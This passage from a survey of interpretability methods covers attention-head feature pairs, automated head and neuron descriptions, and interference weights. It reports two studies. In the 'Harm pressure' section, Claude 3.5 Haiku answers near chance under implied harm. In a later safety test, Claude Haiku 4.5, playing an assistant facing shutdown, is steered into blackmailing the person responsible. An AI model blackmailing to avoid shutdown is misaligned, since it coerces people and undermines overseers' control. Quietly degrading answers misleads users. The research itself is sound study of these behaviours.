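The analyst also needs to know which heads to look at. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph. Information can pass between distant layers through an enormous number of chains of heads, so the team places features at every layer, which means each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

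Their method shows why Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "B" in the World War II question, which the original graph couldn't show. A small set of heads attends to positions where a "correct answer" feature is active, and attends more strongly when the model must answer a multiple-choice question. Suppressing that feature on 1945 and adding it to another option changed the model's answer. How the model identifies 1945 as correct remains unclear, because error nodes hide the inputs.

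In practice, an attention score usually has several causes. On a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends in "Aunt Mary", one pair of features matches "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and in another pair, both features represent the names of aunts and uncles. Features from different pairs interact only weakly. A label that gave only one of these causes would be incomplete even for this prompt.

The method explains individual scores, but each attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A head may attend to a word mainly because something has lowered the other words' scores, and Kamath and colleagues still have to find such cases by hand. They also label each head only for the prompt being studied and don't expect the label to hold on other prompts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) proposes splitting the score instead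 into contributions from a few interpretable directions in the space of queries and keys.

### Harm pressure

The November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applies feature pairs to a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to questions it can answer. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and the model got all of them right. When the researchers preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

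That is about what guessing between two options would give, whereas a model that simply reversed its choice would reliably pick the wrong answer. In about 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. But the answer-selection heads no longer reliably attended to the correct option, so the problem arose in the attention itself, not in a later layer that flipped the answer.

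The list of feature pairs pointed to a cause. One feature at the query position, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect", is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It interacts with "harm detection" features at the key position. In a typical answer-selection head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs, so it strongly lowers the attention score. The interaction between "refuse and redirect" and the "correct answer" feature was negligible.

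This could produce near-random answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the usual features give the correct option a score of 3 and the wrong one 0. The correct option then gets 95% of the attention split between the two. If the harm features lower only the correct option's score by 3, the scores are equal and each option gets half.

Steering supports this explanation. When the researchers suppressed "refuse and redirect", accuracy rose to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same result, which is good evidence that the effect works through attention. On the key side, suppressing "harm detection" on the correct option didn't consistently help, although strengthening it on the wrong option brought accuracy back to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many layers and features. They also found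 interactions with the error terms that they couldn't explain.

The same heads may be involved in other kinds of withholding. In these heads, a feature for medical symptoms also interacts negatively with "refuse and redirect". By default, the model doesn't attend to a user's symptoms when it declines to diagnose them and recommends a doctor.

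## How can a description of an attention head be generated and checked automatically?

Luger and colleagues needed plots, custom test sentences and a good deal of judgment to describe four heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024, so several groups have had a language model write the descriptions. The model can work from texts on which the head is active or inactive, from the head's weights, or from a record of where the head attends. Each kind of evidence suits different tests, and a description can pass one test and fail another.

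### Descriptions from examples

Since a head has no single activation of its own, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, ranked texts by how strongly they activate a neuron that the head feeds. They used next-token neurons, whose output weights closely match the vector for one token, so that the neuron promotes that token when it fires. For each such neuron in GPT-2 Large, the procedure has four steps:

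1. Run 10,000 prompts through the model and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most. Shorten each prompt from the start, as long as the neuron keeps at least 80% of its activation.
2. For each prompt, take the dot product of each earlier head's output with the neuron's input weights. This measures how much the head contributes to the neuron. A head counts as active if its contribution is more than two standard deviations above the average.
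3. Choose heads that are active on between 25% and 75% of the prompts. Show GPT-4 the active and inactive prompts and have it explain the difference.
4. Give GPT-4 the explanation and ten new prompts, and have it predict which prompts make the head active.

For example, one head activates the "as" neuron after "will be available as early" but not after "other kinds of work, such". GPT-4's explanation was that the head responds to phrases giving an approximate time, a range or a comparison. Two heads activate the "number" neuron, one in rankings ("peaked at number one") and the other in identifiers ("passport number").

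Neo and colleagues scored each explanation by averaging the share of GPT-4's "active" predictions that were right and the share of its "inactive" predictions that were right. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The mean score was 0.575, and giving GPT-4 10 or 30 prompts instead of 20 didn't improve it. Some explanations were good, but the typical one led to predictions only slightly better than guessing.

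A vague explanation can also score well. If GPT-4 makes only one kind of prediction, the score is the accuracy of those predictions. For example, if the head is active on seven of the ten test prompts, an explanation vague enough to fit all ten would score 0.7.

GPT-4 did worst at explaining heads that respond to repeated phrases, such as induction heads. It tended to say that the active prompts were longer or had "a more complex context". They were often longer, but only because of how the researchers had shortened the prompts. Each prompt repeated a different phrase, so there were no shared words for GPT-4 to notice. This is a serious weakness because induction heads are the best-understood kind of head.

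As a causal check, Neo and colleagues ablated individual heads. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head was active than on the others, but the drop was small. Other heads may have the same effect or compensate for the missing one. Even a perfect score in this method would cover only the head's effect on one neuron, on the prompts that activate that neuron most, and wouldn't show which words the head attends to.

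*Attention Lens* (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) tries to read a head's output directly by training a separate translator for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Each translator converts its head's output into a ranked list of tokens. For a request to correct a sentence's grammar, one head's list was mostly common words and punctuation. When the researchers added an instruction to print "Nazi", the list included "Holocaust", "Reich" and "Germany".

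These lists are suggestive but hard to trust. Each translator is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it may learn to guess that prediction from clues in the head's output, even if the head did not help cause it. The translators also have about 5.5 billion parameters in total, roughly 35 times as many as the model they describe. Sakarvadia and colleagues left a quantitative test for later.

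### Descriptions from weights

Any description based on examples depends on which texts the researchers happen to run. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid this problem by working from the OV circuit alone. Their method, MAPS, gives a score to every pair of tokens in the vocabulary:

M(s, t) = uₜᵀ W_O W_V eₛ

Here the vector eₛ represents token s near the start of the model, and the model uses the vector uₜ from its final matrix to compute the logit for t. If M("France", "Paris") is high, the head would promote "Paris" when it attends to "France".

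MAPS can search for heads that perform a known operation. The researcher supplies token pairs such as France–Paris and Egypt–Cairo. A head's score is the fraction of pairs in which the second token is among the head's top outputs for the first, usually the top ten. A head that scores at least 15% counts as implementing the operation. To check this threshold, Elhelo and Geva applied MAPS to random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real weights. No random matrices passed in five of the six models. In the sixth, GPT-2 XL, five passed, compared with 250 real heads.

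MAPS can also describe a head without a prior guess about what it does. It selects the 30 tokens whose vectors the OV circuit shrinks least or stretches most, and lists the five output tokens the head promotes most for each. GPT-4o then describes the pattern or answers "Unclear". One head in Pythia 6.9B maps "weeks" to "months" and "month" to "year", and GPT-4o described the head as extending time periods into longer ones. Another head maps "Roosevelt" to years such as 1943 and 1941.

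GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, with lower rates in the early and last layers. MAPS assumes that a head's output can be read with the same vectors as the model's final output. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) identifies this assumption as the main limitation of methods that translate internal activity into vocabulary tokens. The assumption may explain the lower rate in early layers, whose output later layers need to process further.

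Five graduate students checked the results for 272 randomly chosen heads. They counted a pattern as real only if it appeared in at least 20 of the 30 lists. In 80% of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. When there was a pattern, GPT-4o nearly always described it, and the students rated fewer than 2% of the descriptions as poor.

In 87% of the errors, however, GPT-4o described a pattern that the students couldn't see. These cases made up about 17% of all the heads in the sample. If GPT-4o also described a pattern for 62% of the sample, then more than a quarter of its descriptions were of patterns the students couldn't see. The students compared the descriptions only with the token lists, so their ratings don't show whether a head behaves as described when the model runs.

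Elhelo and Geva tested the known operations on running models. In one experiment, they compared each head's MAPS score with what the head promotes on prompts such as "This is a document about England". Across the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for naming a country's capital, but only 0.36 for finding a word's last letter.

In another experiment, they removed the highest-scoring heads for an operation and measured the model's accuracy on a task that needs it. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

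| Operation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads | Other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Copying names | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Copying any word | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

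After the heads for capitals were removed, the model lost that ability completely but kept the others. The comparative heads were less specialized, since removing them also damaged other tasks. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 154 heads associated with turning nouns into pronouns left accuracy at 0.98. The method had either missed important heads or found ones that the model didn't need.

Even the result for capitals is about a group of 75 heads as a whole, so some of them may not map countries to capitals. The experiment also didn't test the descriptions that GPT-4o wrote, and the only evidence for those is the students' ratings.

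### Descriptions as programs

MAPS leaves out the QK circuit, so its descriptions can't predict where a head will attend. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) describes only the QK circuit, using Python programs. Each program takes a sentence and returns a full table of attention weights, so it makes an exact prediction for any text.

The researchers recorded the attention patterns of every head in four models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each head, they gave a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the strongest attention weights in several sentences. The language model wrote a program that could use standard tools for identifying parts of speech and grammatical relations. The researchers then showed it the sentences on which its program did best and worst, and it revised the program once. They kept whichever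 version did better on new sentences. The 1,664 programs, one per head, cost about $150 in total.

To compare a program's attention weights P with the real weights A, they used a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σᵢⱼ min(Aᵢⱼ, Pᵢⱼ) / Σᵢⱼ max(Aᵢⱼ, Pᵢⱼ)

IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the program puts no weight in the right place. Because the weights in each row sum to 1, IoU equals p / (2 − p), where p is the average share of attention that the program puts in the right place.

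The program written for a head was often a poor match. The mean IoU was 0.46 for GPT-2 small and only 0.28 for the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. So Hayes and colleagues also tried the programs written for the other heads and chose the best match. The best match came from a different head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, and using it raised the means to 0.61 and 0.67. Those figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text gives higher ones, 0.69 and 0.74, along with 0.79 for Llama-3.2-3B. The programs fit much less well for BERT, an older model whose heads can also attend to later words.

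The gap between the two sets of programs suggests that Claude was better at producing varied, plausible patterns than at explaining the head it was shown. The resulting library is still useful because searching it takes little compute. But the best match may describe a head's behavior well without capturing why the head behaves that way.

A program can also get a fairly high IoU while missing the most important part of a head's behavior. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token, where there is little information to move, and 20% on the subject of the sentence. A program that always attends to the first token gets p = 0.8, so its IoU is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67. That equals the TinyLlama average, even though the program leaves out the head's attention to the subject. This could happen in practice, because programs that mainly attend to the first token fit a substantial fraction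 of the heads in GPT-2. Hayes and colleagues also note that many heads in Llama-3.2-3B usually attend to the first token but occasionally do something else.

A correct label can also have a low IoU. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines a head that shows previous-token behavior but puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. A program that put all its attention there would have an IoU of about 0.43 with the head's actual pattern.

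### What happens when programs replace heads

Unlike an ordinary label, a program can replace part of a head's computation. Hayes and colleagues replaced the real attention weights in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B with the programs' weights, starting with the best-matching heads. They left the OV circuits in place, so each head still copied information in its usual way, but from the positions given by the program's weights.

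They measured the damage from replacing heads with programs by the change in perplexity on TinyStories. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well, and it rose by as little as 16% when a quarter of the heads were replaced. On six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science and everyday reasoning, they could replace 30–40% of the heads without a significant loss of accuracy. They concluded that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do.

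That conclusion needs a comparison, because the model might have performed about as well without those heads. Hayes and colleagues ran two comparisons. In one, they gave each head a program from a different category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced 10% of the heads, so the choice of program matters a great deal. But this is a weak test of the original programs, because a bad program can make a head copy the wrong information, which may be worse than copying nothing.

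The more informative comparison was to delete the same heads in the same order. On the benchmarks, deleting heads did about as little harm as replacing them with programs until roughly half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Benchmark results up to those points, including the whole 30–40% range for GPT-2, therefore can't show that the programs captured what the heads do. Only the later replacements, where deletion did more harm than replacement, provide that evidence.

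The programs do somewhat better when judged by perplexity. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. Hayes and colleagues think that the first heads they replaced mostly attend to the first token and contribute little.

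*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, deleting a single head that put most of its attention on the first token hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although some early heads in Llama 3.1 8B were exceptions. Heads that attend mostly to the first token are also among the easiest to imitate with a program, so replacing the best matches first tends to select heads that contribute little to the model's performance.

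Sok and colleagues also found a reason to prefer perplexity to benchmarks, since a model can get much worse at predicting text and still answer most benchmark questions correctly. When they removed a quarter of the heads from Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55, but average benchmark accuracy fell only from 0.673 to 0.631.

Attention patterns alone don't identify every head that can be switched off with little effect. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models and found that, on average, they could switch off more than 12% of the heads on a given input while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. A small output compared with other heads in the same layer was usually the best sign of an inactive head. Looking only for attention to the first token would have missed inactive heads amounting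 to more than 7% of the total.

Focused attention doesn't prove that a head matters. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a model for tabular data, describes two heads in the same layer with equally concentrated attention, only one of which had a large effect when ablated.

Outperforming deletion is also fairly easy. A head that always attends to the first token adds nearly the same vector everywhere, and later layers may rely on that vector. Deleting the head removes the vector, which even a crude program would preserve. Hayes and colleagues didn't compare their programs with a fixed pattern, such as the head's average attention at each position, so it's unclear how much of the advantage comes from the details of the programs.

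### One head under different tests

The verdict on a description can depend heavily on the test, as it does for head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Earlier research on how this model completes sentences with the right person's name didn't list this head among those that copy names. MAPS gave it a score of 0.88 for name copying, which means that when the head attends to a name, its OV circuit makes that name the top choice 88% of the time. From this score, "copies names" looks like a good label.

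Elhelo and Geva then ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name. The head's top output was that name only 23% of the time, so the label failed. On another prompt, "John->John; Donna->Donna;" followed by a new name and an arrow, the figure was 92%.

The label describes the OV circuit correctly but leaves out when the head attends to names. When the researchers forced the unlisted name-copying heads to attend only to the name, the heads' outputs had a correlation of 0.94 with their MAPS scores. "Copies a name when the text calls for repeating it" would fit both prompts, but so would "copies a name that comes before an arrow". Choosing between them would take more prompts or an analysis of the QK circuit.

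The other tests would leave different questions open about this head:

| Test of "copies names" | What a pass would show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People compare the label with the MAPS token lists | The label summarizes the lists well | The head may rarely attend to names |
| GPT-4 predicts when the head activates a particular neuron | The label works for that neuron's strongest prompts | The head may do something else through other neurons |
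| Researchers delete all the heads with this label | The model needs some of these heads to copy names | This head may not be one of them |
| A program imitates the head's attention | The program finds the right positions | It says nothing about copying names |
| The program does less harm than deletion | The attention pattern preserves something useful | A simpler pattern might work equally well |

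### Rules that cover both circuits

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) use rules to describe both where attention heads in GPT-2 small attend and what they output. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each head, then used the weights of its query-key and output-value circuits to search for pairs of input features that activate each output feature. In the rule "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", the word "speaks" makes the head attend to the city, and the city promotes "English".

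Friedman and colleagues tested the rules by using them to predict whether a feature would be active on texts where it fired strongly and on random texts where it didn't fire. About 100 such rules were enough to describe most of the features well, although they worked less well in later layers. This test is easier than predicting how active a feature will be, because it leaves out weak activations.

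The method also found rules that a list of top examples would not show. One feature seems to mark the end of a web address. At "com", the head attends to an earlier "://", but if "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Suppose, for illustration, that "://" has an attention score of 3 and "twitter" a score of 5. Ignoring other tokens, "://" gets all the attention when "twitter" is absent and only about 12% when it is present. Texts containing "twitter" therefore tend not to appear among the feature's strongest examples, so a person or language model reading those examples would not think to mention the exception.

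Exceptions like this are common, even in the first layer. Friedman and colleagues tested features in that layer by adding each feature's distracting word to the start of texts that should have activated it. Each extra copy of the word reduced the activation further. Other features depend on counts, such as one that responds more strongly when the word "games" has appeared several times.

These rules are more precise than "copies names" but much harder to read, because one output feature can have a hundred rules and a head can have many such features. A person or another language model would still have to summarize the rules, and the summary could lose the exceptions that made them accurate.

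## Can a feature be explained by what it is connected to?

Friedman and colleagues described what an attention head writes by listing the features that trigger it. A similar approach could work for any feature or neuron, describing it from lists of the labeled units that excite it and the ones it excites, as well as from texts. Analysts already do this by hand for the abstract features in the middle layers of an attribution graph, and several groups have automated it with encouraging results. But the weights between features are often misleading, and a description built from other descriptions can repeat their mistakes.

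### Virtual weights and edges

An analyst can read a feature's connections from the model's weights or measure them on a prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that transcoders separate the two neatly. For each unit of its activation, a feature s adds a fixed vector dₛ to the residual stream. A feature t in a later layer responds to the stream along another fixed vector, eₜ. The dot product of these vectors is the virtual weight from s to t:

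v(s→t) = dₛ · eₜ

Multiplying the virtual weight by the activation of s on a prompt gives the edge, as in an attribution graph. If dₛ is (1, 2, 0) and eₜ is (0.5, 1, −1), the virtual weight is 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 2.5. On a prompt where s has an activation of 2, the edge is 5. On a prompt where s is inactive, the edge is 0, but the virtual weight is still 2.5.

This covers only the direct route at one token position. In a full attribution graph, the weights also depend on the prompt, through attention patterns and normalization.

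Virtual weights are attractive because they can be computed without any text and are the same in every context. If analysts could trust these weights, they could describe each feature once instead of once per prompt. However, a virtual weight doesn't show whether its two features are ever active together.

### When the texts alone are confusing

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. The texts that activate feature 619 fall into several groups. Texts within a group have something in common, but no general pattern is visible across groups.

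To find what excites the feature, the researchers then calculated how much every earlier token in each text contributes through each attention head. This contribution is the attention weight multiplied by the match between what the head copies from that token and the vector eₜ. They hid all the tokens except the main contributors and the one where the feature fires. The remaining tokens were mostly earlier mentions of the same thing, or words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter". The feature responds to references to something the reader can already identify. The subject changes from text to text, so a label based on subjects would have missed this.

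A feature's outputs are sometimes more informative than its inputs. Feature 91 in layer 21 fires on "on" and on certain verbs, but its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts: the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing machine-written label, based on when the neuron fires, doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, so a neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still contribute only one concept at a time.

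Connections can also distinguish features that look alike. In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner examined two features that are active when a model answers a question about the color of grass. Both fire on the word "green", promote green-related tokens, and sit in similar layers. Suppressing the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second leaves it unchanged. The first excites features for naming colors, including one for "say green". The second mainly excites features for hex codes, which are six-character codes for colors on web pages.

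To test whether such lists help a language model, they collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Evidence given for each feature | Score (lower is better) |
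|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and the features it excites or suppresses | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With texts alone, Opus did barely better than chance. The downstream features helped more than the promoted tokens, but they improved the right feature's average rank in a group of five only from about 2.8 to 2.5. With just ten groups, that improvement is uncertain.

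The same approach was useful in a safety test where Claude Haiku 4.5 plays an assistant about to be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognizes the test and refuses. Several features related to desperation seemed like possible causes of blackmail, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Of these features, only that one made the model blackmail the person when strengthened.

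### WeightLens and CircuitLens

Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed two methods that use connections to write descriptions. WeightLens describes transcoder features from weights, without a language model as explainer. It starts with the earliest layer and treats each feature as follows:

1. Compute the weights from every vocabulary token to the feature, and from the feature to every output token. Keep only the outliers, which in GPT-2 small are at least four standard deviations from the mean.
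2. Compute the virtual weights from features in earlier layers and again keep the outliers. Add the tokens in those features' descriptions to the list of candidates.
3. Run the model on the candidates and discard any that don't activate the feature.
4. Merge different forms of the same word. The tokens that remain are the description, optionally with the output tokens that the feature promotes.

This produced a description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the other features depend on context, so no token reliably activates them.

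A language model graded the descriptions of about 250 features per layer by writing new texts from each one and checking whether they activated the feature. It also checked whether the feature stayed inactive on unrelated texts, a measure called purity. WeightLens descriptions matched or beat labels written from activating texts on the first test, but did worse on purity. That makes sense if many of the features also respond to contexts that a list of tokens can't express.

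WeightLens works best on features that were already easy to label. Where it found no valid tokens, labels written from texts also scored poorly. It can therefore replace an explainer on simple features, using less compute, but it leaves the difficult ones unexplained. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, had some success in finding neurons that respond to context. The paper studies first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely. The combined output of these heads is close to a linear summary of the surrounding text, and Gibson used the weights and a single sample text to find hundreds of neurons that respond to that summary.

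CircuitLens deals with features that depend on context, like feature 619. It samples 100 texts from across the feature's whole range of activation. For each text, it finds the earlier features and attention heads that contributed unusually strongly. It then groups the texts by how much their contributors overlap. If the contributors are A, B and C in one text and B, C and D in another, the texts share two of four contributors, so their similarity is 0.5. A language model describes the visible tokens in each group and combines the results into one description.

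In Gemma-2 2B, this gave an average of 1.05 groups per feature in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7 and about 3 in layers 12 and 21. Different groups don't always have different meanings, since the texts for feature 619 formed several groups even though one rule covers them all. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that better settings might avoid such splits.

CircuitLens did best when given the same 2.3 billion tokens of text as one of the text-based methods. With 24 million tokens, about a hundredth as many, it was still competitive with the text-based methods and sometimes better. Knowing the circuit therefore seems to make up for having fewer examples. But every method scored poorly when the grading tested whether changing a feature's activity moved the output in the direction the description implied. The researchers suggest that models have many redundant features, so intervening on groups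 of features might be a fairer test.

### Goodfire's neuron modes

The interpretability company Goodfire applied the idea to raw neurons. Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's project on neuron labels, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most apparently unrelated uses of a neuron turn out to be related. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fired on texts that seemed unrelated to the ship, but in many of them the next word was "boat". The labeling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

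Cammarata estimates, from preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They also depend on which activations researchers ignore as too weak and on what they count as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report the supporting experiments, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They trace a neuron's subcircuit, which is how earlier neurons drive its activation and how later neurons use its output. A neuron's subcircuit can differ from one context to another, and they sort these subcircuits into modes, each representing one computational role. *NeuronScope* (2026) also divides a neuron's behavior into modes, using AI agents, but it bases them on the meaning of the texts that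 activate the neuron most. It could therefore put two texts on different subjects into separate modes even if the neuron plays the same computational role in both.

Most of the neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more causal influence than the rest. One exception is a Colorado neuron with a rare Tornado mode. An explainer given only a few strong examples could easily miss such a mode, and a short label such as "Colorado" would be right most of the time.

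Agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions in ordinary language. Tigges and colleagues report three results for descriptions written this way:

- **Detection:** A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation:** The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations simulated from its description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
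- **Input synthesis:** A language model used the description to write new texts. These made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative. This test measures whether the model can use the simulated activations, while OpenAI's original score measures only whether they rise and fall with the real ones. Detection is much easier, because a random passage rarely resembles the texts that activate a specialized neuron. A description that covered only Colorado, and not tornadoes, could do very well at detection and could also produce record activations.

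These figures don't show how much the subcircuits contributed, since the agents could also learn from texts and their own experiments. The descriptions are also most precise for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that this is enough because strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's predictions. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

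That figure comes from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss is allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, where every token passes through the whole MLP, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest because it has so many more in total. Even if every neuron had a good description, explaining one prediction by a large model could involve an enormous number of them.

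### Interference weights

Goodfire's method traces connections on actual texts. Methods that rely on virtual weights have a further problem. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the features' vectors can't all be independent, and two unrelated features may still have a large virtual weight between them. Researchers call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant to the model's behavior or make it worse.

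In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits.

They call a weight helpful if removing it increases the model's loss, on average, and harmful if removing it reduces the loss. They also estimate its effectiveness, or how much it changes the model's predictions in either direction. For a virtual weight w from a source s to the logit of token j,

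effectiveness = ½ w² × E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the source's activation, pⱼ is the probability of token j, and E is the average over the training text. Suppose the source is always active at 1. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, a hundred times as much. A large weight has almost no effect if other parts of the model have already ruled out its target.

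This happens when the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The largest weight from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell in the ranking and "E" came second.

Inputs can be just as misleading. One feature fires strongly only on line breaks, mostly in computer code, but a list of its strongest exciting inputs would make it look like a feature for position. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and attention roughly cancels their effect. The weight from the line-break token is small. The feature gets its main signal from attention to earlier code, and large negative weights from spaces and similar tokens stop it from firing on them.

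Large weights are sometimes helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to parts of Chinese characters. But an analyst can't tell from size alone whether a large weight is helpful.

Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. This confirms that most virtual weights matter very little, but it doesn't make the rest easy to interpret. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average. Keeping only 2% of the virtual weights would still leave about twice as many weights as the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would help more than a better filter.

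It isn't clear whether the proportions are similar in large models, but the problem exists there too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens of text. Ameisen and colleagues therefore introduced TWERA, which adjusts each virtual weight for how strongly its two features are active together. Goel and colleagues used TWERA to choose the downstream features in their ranking test. TWERA removes connections that the model never uses, but it lacks one of the main advantages of reading weights because its results depend on the texts used to calculate it.

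As a different safeguard, WeightLens runs the model on each input token, which should remove many misleading connections. It can't check promoted output tokens this way, and those could include mistakes like "utions". Edges measured on a prompt avoid unused connections, which was the original reason for building attribution graphs one prompt at a time.

### Labels built from other labels

A description based on real connections can still be wrong if the connected features are mislabelled. Suppose feature X fires on "court" and "serve" and excites feature Y. A language model labels X "legal proceedings", then labels Y "lawsuits" because its main input, X, is labelled "legal proceedings". Both features could be about tennis, but if the model now reviews X, the label on Y seems to confirm its first guess, only because that label was derived from the guess.

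WeightLens avoids circles like this by working in one direction. Each description depends only on earlier layers, and the earliest ones depend on tokens. If a feature inherits "sorry" and "refund" but fires only on "sorry", the check on the running model removes "refund". But the check can't add anything. If the earlier description had left out "sorry", the later one would too, unless the token had a large direct weight of its own.

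Methods that also use the labels of downstream features need some evidence that doesn't come from another label. Attribution profiles, for example, describe a feature directly by the input tokens and output logits it connects, which limits how far mistakes can build up along a chain of labels. An intervention gives stronger evidence, especially when the description predicts a result that wasn't used to write it.

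Goel and colleagues tested their description of the seemingly inactive "green" feature in this way. Its connections suggested it was about hex codes, so they asked the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing the feature, which had not changed the answer to the question about grass, changed this answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

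## How does a fully automatic pipeline turn an attribution graph into labeled groups?

When Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they had to exclude 12 neurons, then filter and group the rest by hand. They concluded that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needed principled ways to group neurons and describe the groups. They then built ADAG (2026), a pipeline that traces circuits for a set of prompts, groups the neurons into supernodes and labels each supernode, all without human help.

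### Describing a neuron by its causes and effects

The Dallas circuit shows why labels for single neurons are a poor basis for grouping. The labels came from the public database in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). It covers all 458,752 neurons in the model and describes the texts on which each one fires most strongly. One of the two neurons in the hand-made "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes a neuron for words ending in "un". A program that compared only these labels would have little reason to put either neuron in the group where it belongs on this prompt.

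ADAG instead gives each neuron an attribution profile with two parts. Input attribution measures how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. Output contribution measures how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit of each possible next token. If v is the neuron's activation, eₜ the vector for input token t, and yₖ the logit of output token k, then

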